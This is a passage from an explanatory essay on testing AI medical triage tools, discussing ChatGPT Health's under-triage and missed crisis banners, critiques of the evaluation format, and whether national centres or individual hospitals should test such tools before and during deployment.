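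Race and sex made no significant difference to the chatbot's triage. In clear cases that needed care within two days, it under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 7.5, so the test could not rule out a large disparity. In borderline cases, a comment that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%.

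In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as patients' messages, the rate was 50% for free-text replies and 21% when the model had to reply with one letter. Every under-triaged free-text reply still counted as advice to see a doctor within 48 hours. These replies typically said to go that same day, and often explained when to go to the emergency room instead.

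This is a reason not to treat 52% as a general failure rate, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. The physician who checked their scoring also doubted that the asthma case was an emergency. If it was not, 28 of the 33 failures would no longer count. That objection is stronger for the version with symptoms alone. In the version with test results, the patient had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide despite breathing fast. Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing asthma guidelines, treat this as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. The chatbot advised waiting up to two days in 13 of 16 answers.

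A second finding is harder to attribute to the lettered answers. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes thoughts of suicide. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them. In two other scenarios where the person had a method in mind, it did not appear in any of the 64 conversations. Adding laboratory results to a message is an ordinary perturbation that OpenAI could have tested before launch.

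Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the product is built for conversations with follow-up questions and was available to only a limited number of people at the time. The objection about follow-up questions is partly fair, because the test prompt forbade them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask follow-up questions before the tester scores its advice. Limited access is a reasonable argument for a gradual launch, provided that someone tests the product during it. John Mafi, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NBC News that such a tool needs a controlled trial before release.

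Outside testers could not choose or lock the model behind ChatGPT Health, so nobody can be sure of repeating their test on the same version, a problem that a hospital can avoid. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as a test at a single point in time and announces plans to evaluate updated versions.

### National centres or local tests?

National testing centres could employ statisticians and security experts whom most hospitals cannot afford, keep their test questions private, and collect enough cases from small patient groups to compare error rates. They would also spare hospitals from repeating the same work. The case for local testing is that a centre would have to test one configuration, while hospitals change the prompts, connect different record software and serve different patients. For example, a centre's certificate could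 not show that a particular hospital's software opens the right file when two patients share a name.

A centre and the hospital can divide the work. The centre is the better place to red-team a model and compare patient groups, while the hospital has to test record retrieval, local abbreviations and staff behaviour. Even this share may be too much for a small hospital. At one with 10,000 arrivals a year, 500 of them urgent, the silent trial in the example would last almost two years, and the vendor would probably replace the model before the trial ended.

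Small hospitals could instead pool their cases, if they agree to run the same configuration. The Nairobi trial is a good precedent, because its clinics contributed between 285 and 1,489 patients each, too few for any of them to answer the question alone. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics and varied little between them. But the clinics shared an owner, a record system and a quality programme, so unrelated hospitals may differ more. Each hospital would still need to run its own privacy tests.

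### The cost of waiting

If a tool works, delaying its use for testing also harms patients. An earlier study at Penda Health, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. At that rate, a six-month delay would mean 11,000 visits with diagnostic errors that the tool could have prevented. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her spot a child's condition that may need surgery. She would otherwise have sent the child home.

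The later trial weakens this argument, since fewer documented errors did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures. But the most favourable reading of its result is 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be a large benefit to withhold from a busy clinic. The harm from waiting also depends on the care patients have now, and is greater where a clinical officer works without a senior colleague than in a department where experienced nurses already triage well.

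Careful testing need not take years. The Nairobi trial enrolled 9,691 patients in twelve weeks. When a hospital has too few licences or trainers to introduce a tool everywhere at once, it can choose at random which nurses get it first. The hospital can then compare the two groups until the remaining nurses get the tool, and those nurses wait no longer than they otherwise would.
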